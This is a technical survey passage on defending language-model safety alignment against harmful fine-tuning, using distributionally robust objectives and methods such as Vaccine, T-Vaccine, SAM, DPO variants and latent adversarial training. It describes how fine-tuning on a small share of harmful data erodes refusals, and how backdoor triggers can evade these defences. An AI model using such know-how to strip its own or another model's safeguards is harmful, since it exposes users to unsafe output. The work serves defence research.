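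Other divergences don't solve the problem. Kuhn and colleagues show that the Pearson chi-squared divergence also excludes new points, while the reverse KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)$ and total variation allow them. But reverse KL is infinite unless $Q$ keeps some probability at every original vector, and fine-tuning usually moves them all. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event, so it ignores how far the vectors move. If every vector moves by 0.001 to an unoccupied place, total variation reaches its maximum of 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution. Total variation is better suited to modeling tampering with the alignment data. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to Peter Huber's contamination model, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source.

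The same movement of 0.001 shifts the distribution by at most 0.001 in Wasserstein distance. Unlike KL divergence, Wasserstein distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the radii for different threats can be added. Suppose a new population of prompts lies within 0.3 of the old one in the aligned model's hidden space, and fine-tuning then moves every vector by at most 0.5. The new prompts in the fine-tuned model then lie within 0.8 of the original distribution.

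A KL ball can represent movement if its centre is not a finite sample. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each hidden vector. The KL divergence between the noisy vector before and after a shift $\delta$ is $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so with $\sigma=1$ a shift of norm 1.5 gives a divergence of 1.125. The resulting guarantee covers the average loss under this noise, but the deployed model runs without it.

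### Three limits on hidden shifts

A norm ball can limit the shifts of several prompts in different ways. Write $\delta_i$ for the shift of prompt $i$. The sets below allow one common shift, separately bounded shifts, and shifts that draw on a pooled budget:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal C_{\text{common}}&=\{(\delta,\dots,\delta):\ \|\delta\|\le\rho\},\\
\mathcal C_{\text{separate}}&=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N):\ \|\delta_i\|\le\rho\ \text{ for every } i\},\\
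\mathcal C_{\text{pooled}}&=\Big\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N):\ \tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\le\rho^2\Big\}.
\end{aligned}$$

At the same radius, the pooled set contains the separate set, which contains the common set. The table below gives the approximate largest rise in average loss for each set when the radius is small, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on prompt $i$ with respect to its hidden vector. The last column uses $\rho=0.1$ and four prompts with one-dimensional hidden states and gradients 3, −1, −1 and −1.

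| Set | Largest rise in average loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift | $\rho\,\lVert\tfrac1N\sum_i g_i\rVert$ | 0 |
| Separate bounds | $\rho\cdot\tfrac1N\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert$ | 0.15 |
| Pooled budget | $\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$ | 0.17 |

With a common shift, whenever the loss on the steep prompt rises, the total loss on the other three falls by the same amount. A model that is fragile on every prompt could therefore look perfectly robust to common shifts.

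Separate bounds correspond to a ball in the Wasserstein-∞ distance,

$$W_\infty(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\|z-z'\| ,$$

which is the longest journey in the best transport plan. The ball also contains distributions that split one prompt's probability between several destinations, but splitting does not raise the worst case, since an average over destinations cannot exceed the worst of them.

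The pooled budget lies inside a ball in the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the root-mean-square distance moved under the optimal transport plan. In this ball, splitting a prompt's probability among different shifts can increase the share of lost refusals. Suppose there is one prompt, it loses its refusal at a shift of 1.5, and the radius is 0.75. The whole vector cannot move that far, but a quarter of its probability can, because $0.25\times1.5^2=0.75^2$. The ball therefore contains a distribution in which the refusal fails a quarter of the time. With a thousand prompts, splitting adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of lost refusals.

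When fine-tuning moves a few prompts much further than the rest, separate bounds on each prompt need a much larger radius than a pooled budget. If 99 prompts shift by 0.1 and one shifts by 2, separate bounds need a radius of 2 to contain the change, while a pooled budget needs only about 0.22. But the pooled set also lets the adversary concentrate its movement on the most fragile prompts.

The pooled budget is also harder to train with. Under separate bounds, a computer can search for each prompt's worst shift independently. Under a pooled budget, the first-order solution is

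$$\delta_i=\rho\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_j\|g_j\|^2}} ,$$

whose denominator depends on the whole dataset and changes after every update of the model. Bai and colleagues met this problem when training image classifiers. They estimated the denominator from a random 10% of the training set, kept a running average, and gave each batch its own part of the budget.

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the ambiguity set must also specify which tokens and layers the norm covers. Shifts of size 0.1 at each of 32 layers and 100 tokens have a combined Euclidean norm of $0.1\sqrt{3200}\approx5.7$. If the radius limits the whole sequence, it allows a smaller shift per token in a long answer than in a short one.

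None of these sets reflects the structure of a real weight change. A rank-8 LoRA adaptor changes a weight matrix by a product of two thin matrices, so the shifts in that matrix's output lie in the same eight-dimensional subspace for every token of every prompt. In Llama2-7B, the full space has 4,096 dimensions. Separate bounds allow a different direction for each prompt, so they include many combinations of shifts that no such adaptor can produce. A set with this restriction would give a tighter bound, but the provider doesn't know in advance which subspace the customer's training will use.

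### Shifting every layer or only some

Shifts at every layer can reproduce any weight change, but training with them takes memory and may use the radius on layers that matter little for safety. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested how many layers need perturbing by modifying *Vaccine*, which perturbs all 32 layers of Llama2-7B, to perturb only the earliest layers. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.60 with about 20 perturbed layers and 23.75 with all 32.

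Their method, T-Vaccine, chooses the layers by their gradients on harmful data. For a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers, it computes the size of the loss gradient at each layer's hidden embedding, $s_l=\|\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}\|_2$, and turns these sizes into sampling probabilities:

$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}s_k}.$$

At each training step it samples a set $S$ of layers (8 of the 32 by default) and freezes the others. A pass over the safe alignment data gives the gradients at the sampled layers, and the method then adds the perturbation

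$$\varepsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal L}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(S)\|_2},\qquad l\in S,$$

where the denominator is the norm of the gradients at all sampled layers together. A second pass, with the perturbation in place, updates the sampled layers. The method recomputes the probabilities at regular intervals, because the important layers may change during training.

Liu and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B on 2,000 safe examples, used 200 harmful examples to choose layers, and fine-tuned the aligned model on 1,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful data. The table gives the harmful scores.

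| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14.37 | 9.18 | 4.39 |
| 10% | 30.94 | 23.75 | 14.97 |
| 20% | 71.89 | 45.71 | 30.34 |
| 40% | 79.24 | 59.88 | 48.30 |

T-Vaccine's harmful score averaged 19.76, against 27.95 for Vaccine and 39.49 for ordinary alignment. Its fine-tune accuracy averaged 91.96%, slightly above Vaccine's 91.56% but below ordinary alignment's 94.44%. Peak memory fell from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, low enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. When the fine-tuning task was school mathematics, the harmful score was 17.96, against 34.33 for Vaccine. The benefit depends on the model. On Qwen2-7B, ordinary alignment already gave a score of 2.59, and T-Vaccine lowered it only to 2.40.

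Perturbing the late layers may not do harm in itself. The formula fixes the combined size of the perturbation, so with equal gradients each of 8 sampled layers is perturbed twice as much as each of 32 would be. Some of the improvement may come from these larger perturbations in the early layers. Some may also come from freezing the unsampled layers, which T-Vaccine does and Vaccine doesn't. The exact number of sampled layers seems to matter little above a minimum. The harmful score was 20.36 with 5 sampled layers and between 14.17 and 15.77 with 8 to 17.

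Restricting the ambiguity set to selected layers weakens the guarantee. A set that permits shifts in only 8 layers lies inside the set of the same radius that permits them in all 32, so a low worst-case expected loss over the smaller set doesn't bound the loss when other layers shift. Sampling different layers at each training step doesn't fix this, because the adversary still can't shift all the layers in the same step.

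A shift in a later layer can make up for changes in earlier ones. If only layer 20 can shift, adding $e'_{20}-e_{20}$ to its output reproduces everything that fine-tuning did up to that layer, but this shift is the accumulated drift, which may be much larger than any per-layer shift. In general, no shift at layer 20 can reproduce the effects of weight changes in layers 21 to 32. So T-Vaccine's results support it as a training method, but a provider who wants a bound should still evaluate the finished model with shifts in every layer.

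### Perturbing the weights

Since fine-tuning changes weights, the most direct set is a ball around the weights themselves. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced to improve accuracy on new data, trains against the worst model in such a ball. Applied to the alignment loss, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\rho}\ A(\theta+\Delta).$$

In practice, SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, $\Delta=\rho\,\nabla A(\theta)/\|\nabla A(\theta)\|_2$. It then computes the gradient at $\theta+\Delta$ and uses it to update the original weights $\theta$.

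If the customer's training moves the weights by at most $\rho$, the fine-tuned model is one of the candidates in the maximum, and the robust value bounds its alignment loss. This weight-based set includes changes to the last MLP and the output matrix, which a set based on shifts in attention outputs can miss. The adversary must use the same weight change for every prompt, so the set excludes combinations of hidden shifts that no single weight change could produce. It is easy to check whether the fine-tuned model is in the set, because this requires only the distance between its weights and the original weights, without running any prompts.

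Distance between weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. If each of 7 billion weights moves by 0.0001, the total Euclidean distance is about 8.4. A ball of that radius also contains models in which only the few weights that matter most for refusal have moved, by a combined distance of 8.4, and it is probably too much to require a useful model to withstand all such changes. Weights can also move a long way without changing behaviour. In a standard attention layer, multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

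Some kinds of fine-tuning fall outside the ball. Li and colleagues count adapters and prefix tuning among the methods a customer may use, alongside full fine-tuning and LoRA. Adapters are small new modules between existing layers, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors before the text. Both can leave the original weights unchanged. Hidden shifts can represent both methods because the new parts change the vectors that the old layers compute.

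SAM is itself a form of DRO, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, prove. They take the worst case over probability distributions of models instead of distributions of data. For a distribution $\mathbb Q$ over weights, the robust problem is

$$\min_{\mathbb Q}\ \max_{\tilde{\mathbb Q}:\,W_d(\tilde{\mathbb Q},\mathbb Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\theta\sim\tilde{\mathbb Q}}\,[\mathcal L(\tilde\theta)],$$

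where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with movement cost $d$. Suppose $\mathbb Q$ puts all its probability on one model $\theta$. If $d$ is the ordinary distance, the adversary may put 1% of the probability on a model $100\rho$ away, since the average journey is still $\rho$. Nguyen and colleagues recover SAM by making any journey longer than $\rho$ infinitely expensive. All the probability must then stay within $\rho$ of $\theta$, and the adversary does best by putting it on the worst model there.

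This reading fits fine-tuning better than the classical setting does, because the model is the uncertain part and the prompts stay fixed.

The general version can also start from several models or a continuous distribution of them. Nguyen and colleagues train it by making perturbed copies of the current model, moving each copy two noisy steps uphill on different halves of a batch, and averaging the copies' gradients. When run in parallel, this needs about as many gradient computations as SAM. With one copy, a wide residual network reached 84.14% accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100, compared with 82.69% under SAM. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several models that train together, with an extra term that keeps them different from one another. It reports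 gains in image classification and in commonsense reasoning with LLaMA-2. These experiments measure performance at the end of a model's own training, so they don't show whether its safety would survive later training by someone else.

### Perturbing preferences and data

Much of the work that applies DRO to the alignment of language models addresses a change in people or data after training. Its usual starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers that a person or another model has compared. For a prompt $s$ with preferred answer $a^+$ and rejected answer $a^-$, the loss is

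$$\ell(\theta;z)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier version, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that earlier version. The loss is low when the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

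Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst-case average DPO loss over a ball of distributions of prompts, answers and preference labels. The method is called WDPO when the ball is Wasserstein and KLDPO when it is KL. They worry that users in another region, or a few years later, may prefer different answers from the people who supplied the training data. They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model and evaluated them on different reward objectives, where both methods did better than ordinary DPO. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of comparisons $n$, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data.

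*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DoRA for training data that mixes human-preferred answers with answers from other models. DoRA starts from a KL ball, where the worst distribution multiplies each example's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $\lambda$ depends on the ball's radius. With $\lambda=1$, the factor for an example with loss 5 is about 55 times as large as for one with loss 1. If the loss is high because the label is wrong, training concentrates on the mistake.

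Zhu and colleagues therefore train classifiers to estimate how closely each example resembles the human-preferred data, and multiply its loss by the resulting score $\tilde h$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde h(z)\,\ell(\theta;z)}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

If the example with loss 5 has a score of 0.2 and the other has a score of 1, their exponential factors are equal. Adding DoRA to DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 72.9% to 75.4% on a dialogue dataset. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate only from 74.8% to 75.4%, while a competing method for noisy labels reached 77.8%. The experiments all fix $\lambda$ at 1, so they don't guarantee protection at a radius chosen in advance.

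WDPO, KLDPO and DoRA make the classical assumption that the data change and the model stays fixed, so their bounds no longer apply once a customer changes the weights. These methods may still produce a model that is harder to damage, but experiments would have to show this. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* is a partial exception among methods that change the data mix, because it accounts for what fine-tuning makes the model forget.

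A set of data can represent the fine-tuning threat directly if it contains the customer's possible datasets. Let $T(\theta,D)$ be the weights that result from fine-tuning $\theta$ on dataset $D$, and let $\mathcal D$ be the datasets that the provider wants to withstand, such as all those with up to 10% harmful examples. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{D\in\mathcal D}\ A\big(T(\theta,D)\big).$$

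This approach needs no argument about hidden shifts, but each evaluation of the inner objective requires a complete fine-tuning run. Simulating a shorter run takes less compute but covers only short attacks. The set must also include the customer's learning rate and number of steps.

### Coverage and cost

All these sets can miss prompts that the provider never considered. Li and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, in which a model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. After such an attack, the hidden shifts may be small on every ordinary harmful prompt but large when the trigger is added. A ball around the weights can contain the backdoored model, but the bound applies to prompts with the trigger only if the alignment loss includes them.

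When strangers will fine-tune the model, bounding the hidden shift separately in every layer seems the best starting point. These bounds allow for any adaptor architecture and limit the shift for each prompt rather than the average across prompts. If the provider runs the fine-tuning and can restrict the weights, a weight ball is simpler to enforce. Where a set can represent the change, the table assumes that the radius is large enough to include it. The last column refers to the usual approximations, which do not give upper bounds on the robust value.

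| Ambiguity set | Fine-tuning changes it covers | Changes it misses | Cost of the inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball around a finite sample (KLDPO, DoRA) | None; it covers new proportions of existing examples | All weight changes and hidden drift | Very low: a formula with one number to search for |
| Wasserstein ball of preference data (WDPO) | None; it covers altered prompts, answers and preferences | All weight changes | Moderate: an approximate search over nearby data |
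| Common hidden shift | Changes that move all prompts alike | Most real fine-tuning, which moves prompts differently | Low: one search for all prompts |
| Separate hidden shifts, all layers | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and prefixes | Changes after the last shifted layer; prompts that move beyond the radius | An extra forward and backward pass, with perturbations in memory for every layer |
| Pooled hidden shifts, all layers | The same, including cases where a few prompts move far | Changes after the last shifted layer; root-mean-square shifts beyond the radius | The same, plus a quantity that depends on the whole dataset |
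| Hidden shifts in selected layers (T-Vaccine) | Changes up to the last selected layer, if shifts there can absorb the accumulated drift | In general, changes in later layers | Two passes, with about a third less memory than Vaccine |
| Ball around the weights (SAM) | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | New adapters and prefixes; weight changes beyond the radius | An extra forward and backward pass |
| Customer datasets | Any training on the listed data with the listed settings | Other data, methods and settings | Very high: a fine-tuning run for each candidate |

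## Training against worst-case shifts in hidden representations

Once a provider has chosen an ambiguity set, it needs a training procedure that lowers the loss at the set's worst member. For shifts in hidden representations, the standard example is Vaccine, which Huang and colleagues built around this objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_L)\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_L).$$

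Vaccine calls its method perturbation-aware alignment and compares it to SAM and to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on image classifiers. The paper doesn't present the method as DRO, so the distributional reading is an interpretation. In this reading, each data point consists of a prompt, its safe answer and a list of shifts, one per layer, which are all zero in the alignment data. The adversary can't change the text, and changing the shifts uses up its budget, so the distributions within that budget form a Wasserstein ball around the data.

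### One training step

No formula gives the worst shift in a deep network. Vaccine therefore replaces the loss with its tangent at the unshifted vectors, a first-order Taylor approximation. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer $l$, then

$$\ell(\varepsilon)\approx\ell(0)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\varepsilon_l^\top g_l .$$

Each $g_l$ already includes the effect of a shift at layer $l$ on all the later layers. Stack the gradients into one long vector $g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most $\|\varepsilon\|\,\|g\|\le\rho\|g\|$, and the shifts that reach this value are

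$$\hat\varepsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|},\qquad \|g\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_l\|g_l\|^2}.$$

Suppose a network has two layers with gradients of norm 0.03 and 0.04, and $\rho=2$. The combined gradient has norm 0.05, so the shifts have norms $2\times0.03/0.05=1.2$ and $2\times0.04/0.05=1.6$. Together they use the whole budget, since $\sqrt{1.2^2+1.6^2}=2$. The predicted rise in the loss is $2\times0.05=0.1$.

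Each training step runs the same batch through the model twice. The first forward and backward pass computes the gradients with respect to the hidden vectors, which determine the shifts. In the second forward pass, a forward hook (a small function attached to each layer) adds that layer's shift to its output. The second backward pass computes the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights, which the optimiser uses to update them. The software then removes the hooks, so the finished model runs without shifts.

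The second pass treats the shifts as constants, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the shifts are the exact, unique maximiser. Vaccine's shifts are approximate, so its update only approximates a gradient step on the worst-case loss.

### Separate shifts, shared budget

The objective is written with one list of shifts for all prompts, but the algorithm computes a separate shift for every token of every example because it takes gradients at the batch's own hidden vectors. Huang and colleagues' official code has the same structure. It tracks gradients at the hidden embeddings in the first pass and adds the computed perturbation in the second.

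Their memory measurements fit this reading too. Vaccine needed 0.12 GB more than ordinary training on Llama2-7B. One shared vector for each of 32 layers would take less than 0.001 GB, while separate shifts for five examples of about 90 tokens would take roughly 0.12 GB at two bytes per number. (The small overhead also suggests that most of the memory T-Vaccine saves comes from freezing layers, not from perturbing fewer of them.)

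The whole batch still shares one budget, because the algorithm divides by the norm of all the batch's gradients together. This is the pooled set from the previous section, applied to five examples at a time. With $\rho=2$, the root-mean-square shift per example is $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$, although one fragile example can shift by almost the full 2 if the others have small gradients. If the budget is spread evenly over five examples, each with 100 tokens and 32 layers, each vector moves by only about 0.016.

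A provider who copies $\rho=2$ but raises the batch size to 20 halves the root-mean-square shift per example, to about 0.45. Readers can infer little from a published $\rho$ about how far any one prompt's representation may move unless they also know the batch size and typical answer length.

### Why one step is not enough

The second pass computes the real loss at the chosen shifts, so it accounts for curvature in that direction. In the earlier refusal example, the worst direction for the final hidden vector is the same at every radius, so a single step finds the true worst loss.

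In a deep network the worst direction usually changes along the way. A shift at layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, and with it the gradient there. The one-step shift $\hat\varepsilon$ is still a member of the ambiguity set, so

$$\ell(\hat\varepsilon)\ \le\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\ell(\varepsilon).$$

The loss that Vaccine minimises is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

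The two-layer step also shows how large the gap can be. Let $a$ and $b$ be the distances moved along the two gradients, and suppose the true rise in the loss is $0.03a+0.04b+0.05a^2$. The one-step shifts of 1.2 and 1.6 raise the loss by 0.17. Moving about 1.97 in the first layer and 0.35 in the second uses the same budget but raises it by 0.27. The single step put too little of the budget in the first layer because that layer's gradient was smaller at the start.

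A multi-step search, projected gradient ascent, recomputes the gradients after every move:

$$\varepsilon^{k+1}=\Pi_\rho\!\left(\varepsilon^k+\eta\,\frac{g(\varepsilon^k)}{\|g(\varepsilon^k)\|}\right),\qquad \Pi_\rho(u)=u\cdot\min\{1,\rho/\|u\|\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step length, and $\Pi_\rho$ shrinks any shift that exceeds the budget. In the example, repeated small steps lead from the one-step answer to the worst one. To check for this gap in a trained model, a provider can freeze the weights, run this search on held-out prompts from several random starting points, and compare the highest loss with the one-step loss under the same budget. A large difference means training missed part of the ambiguity set, but a small one doesn't prove that training covered it, although it is reassuring, because every starting point may have led to the same local peak.

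This check matters because training can widen the gap. The loss penalises only the damage from one-step shifts, so the optimiser can make those harmless and leave others as damaging as before. Image classifiers trained against one-step attacks sometimes resist those attacks almost perfectly, but their accuracy collapses under an attack with several steps.

Training against a multi-step search takes longer. At about 0.37 seconds per pass on Llama2-7B, ten search steps and one weight update would take around 4 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for Vaccine. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the longer search would be worth the extra time.

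### Results on Llama2-7B

The main experiments date from 2024 and use Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, so they are mainly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues aligned the base model on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful data, and measured the harmful score on 500 unseen prompts.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Fine-tune accuracy, ordinary alignment | Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine |
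|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 3.4 to 9.8 points in every row and reduced accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Even in the best result, though, more than 40% of answers were still unsafe.

The number of fine-tuning examples matters as well. The harmful share here is 5%.

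| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.6 | 41.4 |
| 1,000 | 52.8 | 42.8 |
| 1,500 | 54.6 | 48.6 |
| 2,000 | 57.6 | 51.4 |
| 2,500 | 61.4 | 55.4 |

After training on 2,000 examples, the Vaccine model was about as harmful as the ordinary model was after between 500 and 1,000. On these figures, Vaccine delays the damage more than it limits it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken as training continues.

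The result on school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset) supports the same conclusion. That task needed at least ten times as many training steps as the film reviews, and the harmful score was 65.0 with Vaccine and 68.4 with ordinary alignment. Accuracy was 22.4% with Vaccine and 23.4% with ordinary alignment. Vaccine did much better on general instructions, where it lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to 54.0 and the quality of the answers was slightly higher.

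How the customer's adaptor attaches to the model also affects the outcome. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues merged the alignment adaptor into the weights and trained a fresh one for the customer. When they continued training the same adaptor instead, Vaccine's harmful score on film reviews rose from 48.9 to 55.2. This 6.3-point increase is nearly as large as the 6.8-point gap between Vaccine and ordinary alignment (55.7) when both used a fresh adaptor.

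### Resistance or a better start?

A lower score after fine-tuning could mean that the model resisted the harmful data or that it was safer to begin with. The Vaccine model scored 43.8, apparently before any customer fine-tuning. The best estimate of the ordinarily aligned model's starting score comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to important weights during fine-tuning. With EWC, that model scored 50.6 at every share of harmful data tested, so it probably started near 50.

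If so, fine-tuning with 10% harmful data raised the score by about 4.4 points for Vaccine and 4.6 for ordinary alignment. Most of Vaccine's 7-point advantage would then have existed before fine-tuning on the customer's data. At 5%, Vaccine looks more resistant, since its score fell by a point while the ordinary model's rose by about two. But at 20%, Vaccine's score rose more than the ordinary model's.

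The table in the previous section comparing ordinary alignment, Vaccine and T-Vaccine is better evidence of real resistance. Ordinary alignment and Vaccine were almost equally safe after fine-tuning on clean data, and a gap opened only when the data included harmful examples, so the gap can't come from Vaccine starting out safer.

Some differences between models may also be due to chance. With 500 test prompts and scores near 50, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is about 6 points if the errors are independent. Using the same prompts for both models may reduce it somewhat. This margin excludes the variation from repeating the alignment, and Huang and colleagues report no error bars. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested a hybrid of Vaccine and another defence, and found that two runs of the same configuration differed by about as much as several of the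 competing methods did.

One of Vaccine's own variants gives more reason for caution. Vaccine roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on an A100 processor. For the 20,000 steps of alignment that means about four hours instead of two, which is a small price for a cost the provider pays once. Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing only some of the steps:

| Steps with a perturbation | Harmful score | Time per step relative to ordinary alignment |
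|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary alignment) | 59.2 | 1 |
| Every step (Vaccine) | 50.4 | 1.93 |
| One in 100 | 51.0 | 1.02 |
| One in 1,000 | 52.0 | 1.004 |
| One in 10,000 | 53.2 | 1.002 |

When only one step in 10,000 was perturbed, or about two steps in the whole of alignment, the harmful score was still 6 points lower than with none. Two steps seem unlikely to make a model robust to all hidden shifts up to a given size. Run-to-run variation seems a likelier explanation for much of that difference. It could also account for a similar part of the other results, including the apparent benefit of perturbing one step in 100 for little extra compute.

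In more recent tests, Li and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness depends jointly on the model's architecture and its state of alignment. This is another reason not to apply the numbers to newer models.

### Gradient directions and random noise

If searching for the worst case helps, the resulting shifts should protect better than random ones. Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shifts with Gaussian noise. With a noise variance of 0.005, the harmful score was 56.0 and accuracy on film reviews was 73.8%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for gradient-based shifts with $\rho=2$. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing between positive and negative.

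The gradient-based shifts clearly gave a better trade-off, but the experiment compared them with much larger random shifts. Even if the noise were a single 4,096-number vector per layer, a variance of 0.005 would give it a total norm of about 26 across the layers, and separate noise for each token would make the norm far larger. Vaccine limited its shifts to a total norm of 2 for the whole batch.

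At equal size, the gradient-based shift would probably have an even larger advantage over a random shift in raising the loss. Across 32 layers there are 131,072 directions, and a random shift typically has only about 1/362 of its length along the gradient. In the two-layer step, a random shift of norm 2 in that many dimensions would change the loss by about 0.0003 to first order, while the gradient-based shift changes it by 0.1. Only an experiment at matched size could settle whether the larger loss during training leads to a safer model after fine-tuning.

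### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

Vaccine is based on the harmful embedding drift hypothesis. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues identify drift as the cause of broken alignment, but they call this a conjecture when they present their measurements, which is the wording the evidence supports.

In one sense the hypothesis has to be true, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers only through its hidden vectors or its output matrix. The hypothesis is informative only if it is about the amount of drift, meaning that more drift makes a model less safe and that a model that tolerates a given amount will stay safe.

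The main evidence that drift weakens alignment is that drift and the harmful score rise together as the share of harmful fine-tuning data grows. There is also some evidence from timing. During fine-tuning of the ordinary model, drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the alignment loss at around step 1,500. This order is consistent with drift causing the rise in loss, but the same weight updates cause both, and drift may just become visible sooner. Both stayed lower with Vaccine, but this doesn't isolate the effect of drift either, because Vaccine also changes the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

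A model with no safety training fits the hypothesis poorly. It drifted less than the aligned model, yet its harmful score rose from 34.2 with clean data to 81.0 with 5% harmful data. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how the model answered. After fine-tuning on film reviews alone, it replied to harmful prompts with single words, which the moderation model marked as harmless. For example, it answered "blind" when asked how to blind someone temporarily. A few harmful examples taught it to answer in full sentences. These answers were harmful, so the score rose, even though learning to write them took relatively little drift.

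This model had no safety training to lose, so the result isn't a direct refutation. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is a stronger counterexample, because the model became harmful while drifting less than it does in ordinary harmless training. There is also evidence that safety can fail while the model's internal representation of harm stays intact.

To test the drift's effect directly, one could copy the aligned model's hidden vectors into the fine-tuned model at a chosen layer and check whether refusals return. One could also add shifts to the aligned model that match the real drift in size but point in random directions. If the aligned model still refused under the random shifts but not under the real ones, direction would matter more than size, and a ball that treats all directions alike would include many harmless shifts.

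### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses nearly the same objective for a different purpose. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give each example its own shift with its own limit, and search for the worst shift with several steps of projected gradient ascent. They assume that no attacker can access the hidden layers, but hope that training against shifts there will protect against failures that developers haven't foreseen, such as new attacks on the input or a backdoor (which they call a trojan) already in the model.

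The latent adversarial training (LAT) experiments included a comparison that the Vaccine experiments lack, with random hidden noise of the same norm. On an image classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness throughout, both for 18 attacks not used in training and for backdoors. On a text classifier, LAT did best where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, but it didn't always beat random noise, and its advantage over perturbing the input embeddings was only about 1%.

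In some configurations, latent adversarial training (LAT) has made a language model more susceptible to its backdoor. A model can evidently become less robust outside the ambiguity set while becoming more robust inside it, so a provider should test for backdoors separately even after robust training succeeds.

The adversary in both Vaccine and this version of LAT only tries to make the safe answer unlikely. It can succeed by pushing the model into nonsense, which is no safety failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. For a prompt $x$ with safe answer $y$ and harmful answer $\tilde y$, it looks for the shift

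$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big\{-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)\big\},$$

which makes the harmful answer likely and the safe one unlikely. The model then trains to give the safe answer despite this shift. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers with a separate limit for each. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others, which suggests that Vaccine might also gain from a targeted adversary, provided the alignment data include harmful answers.

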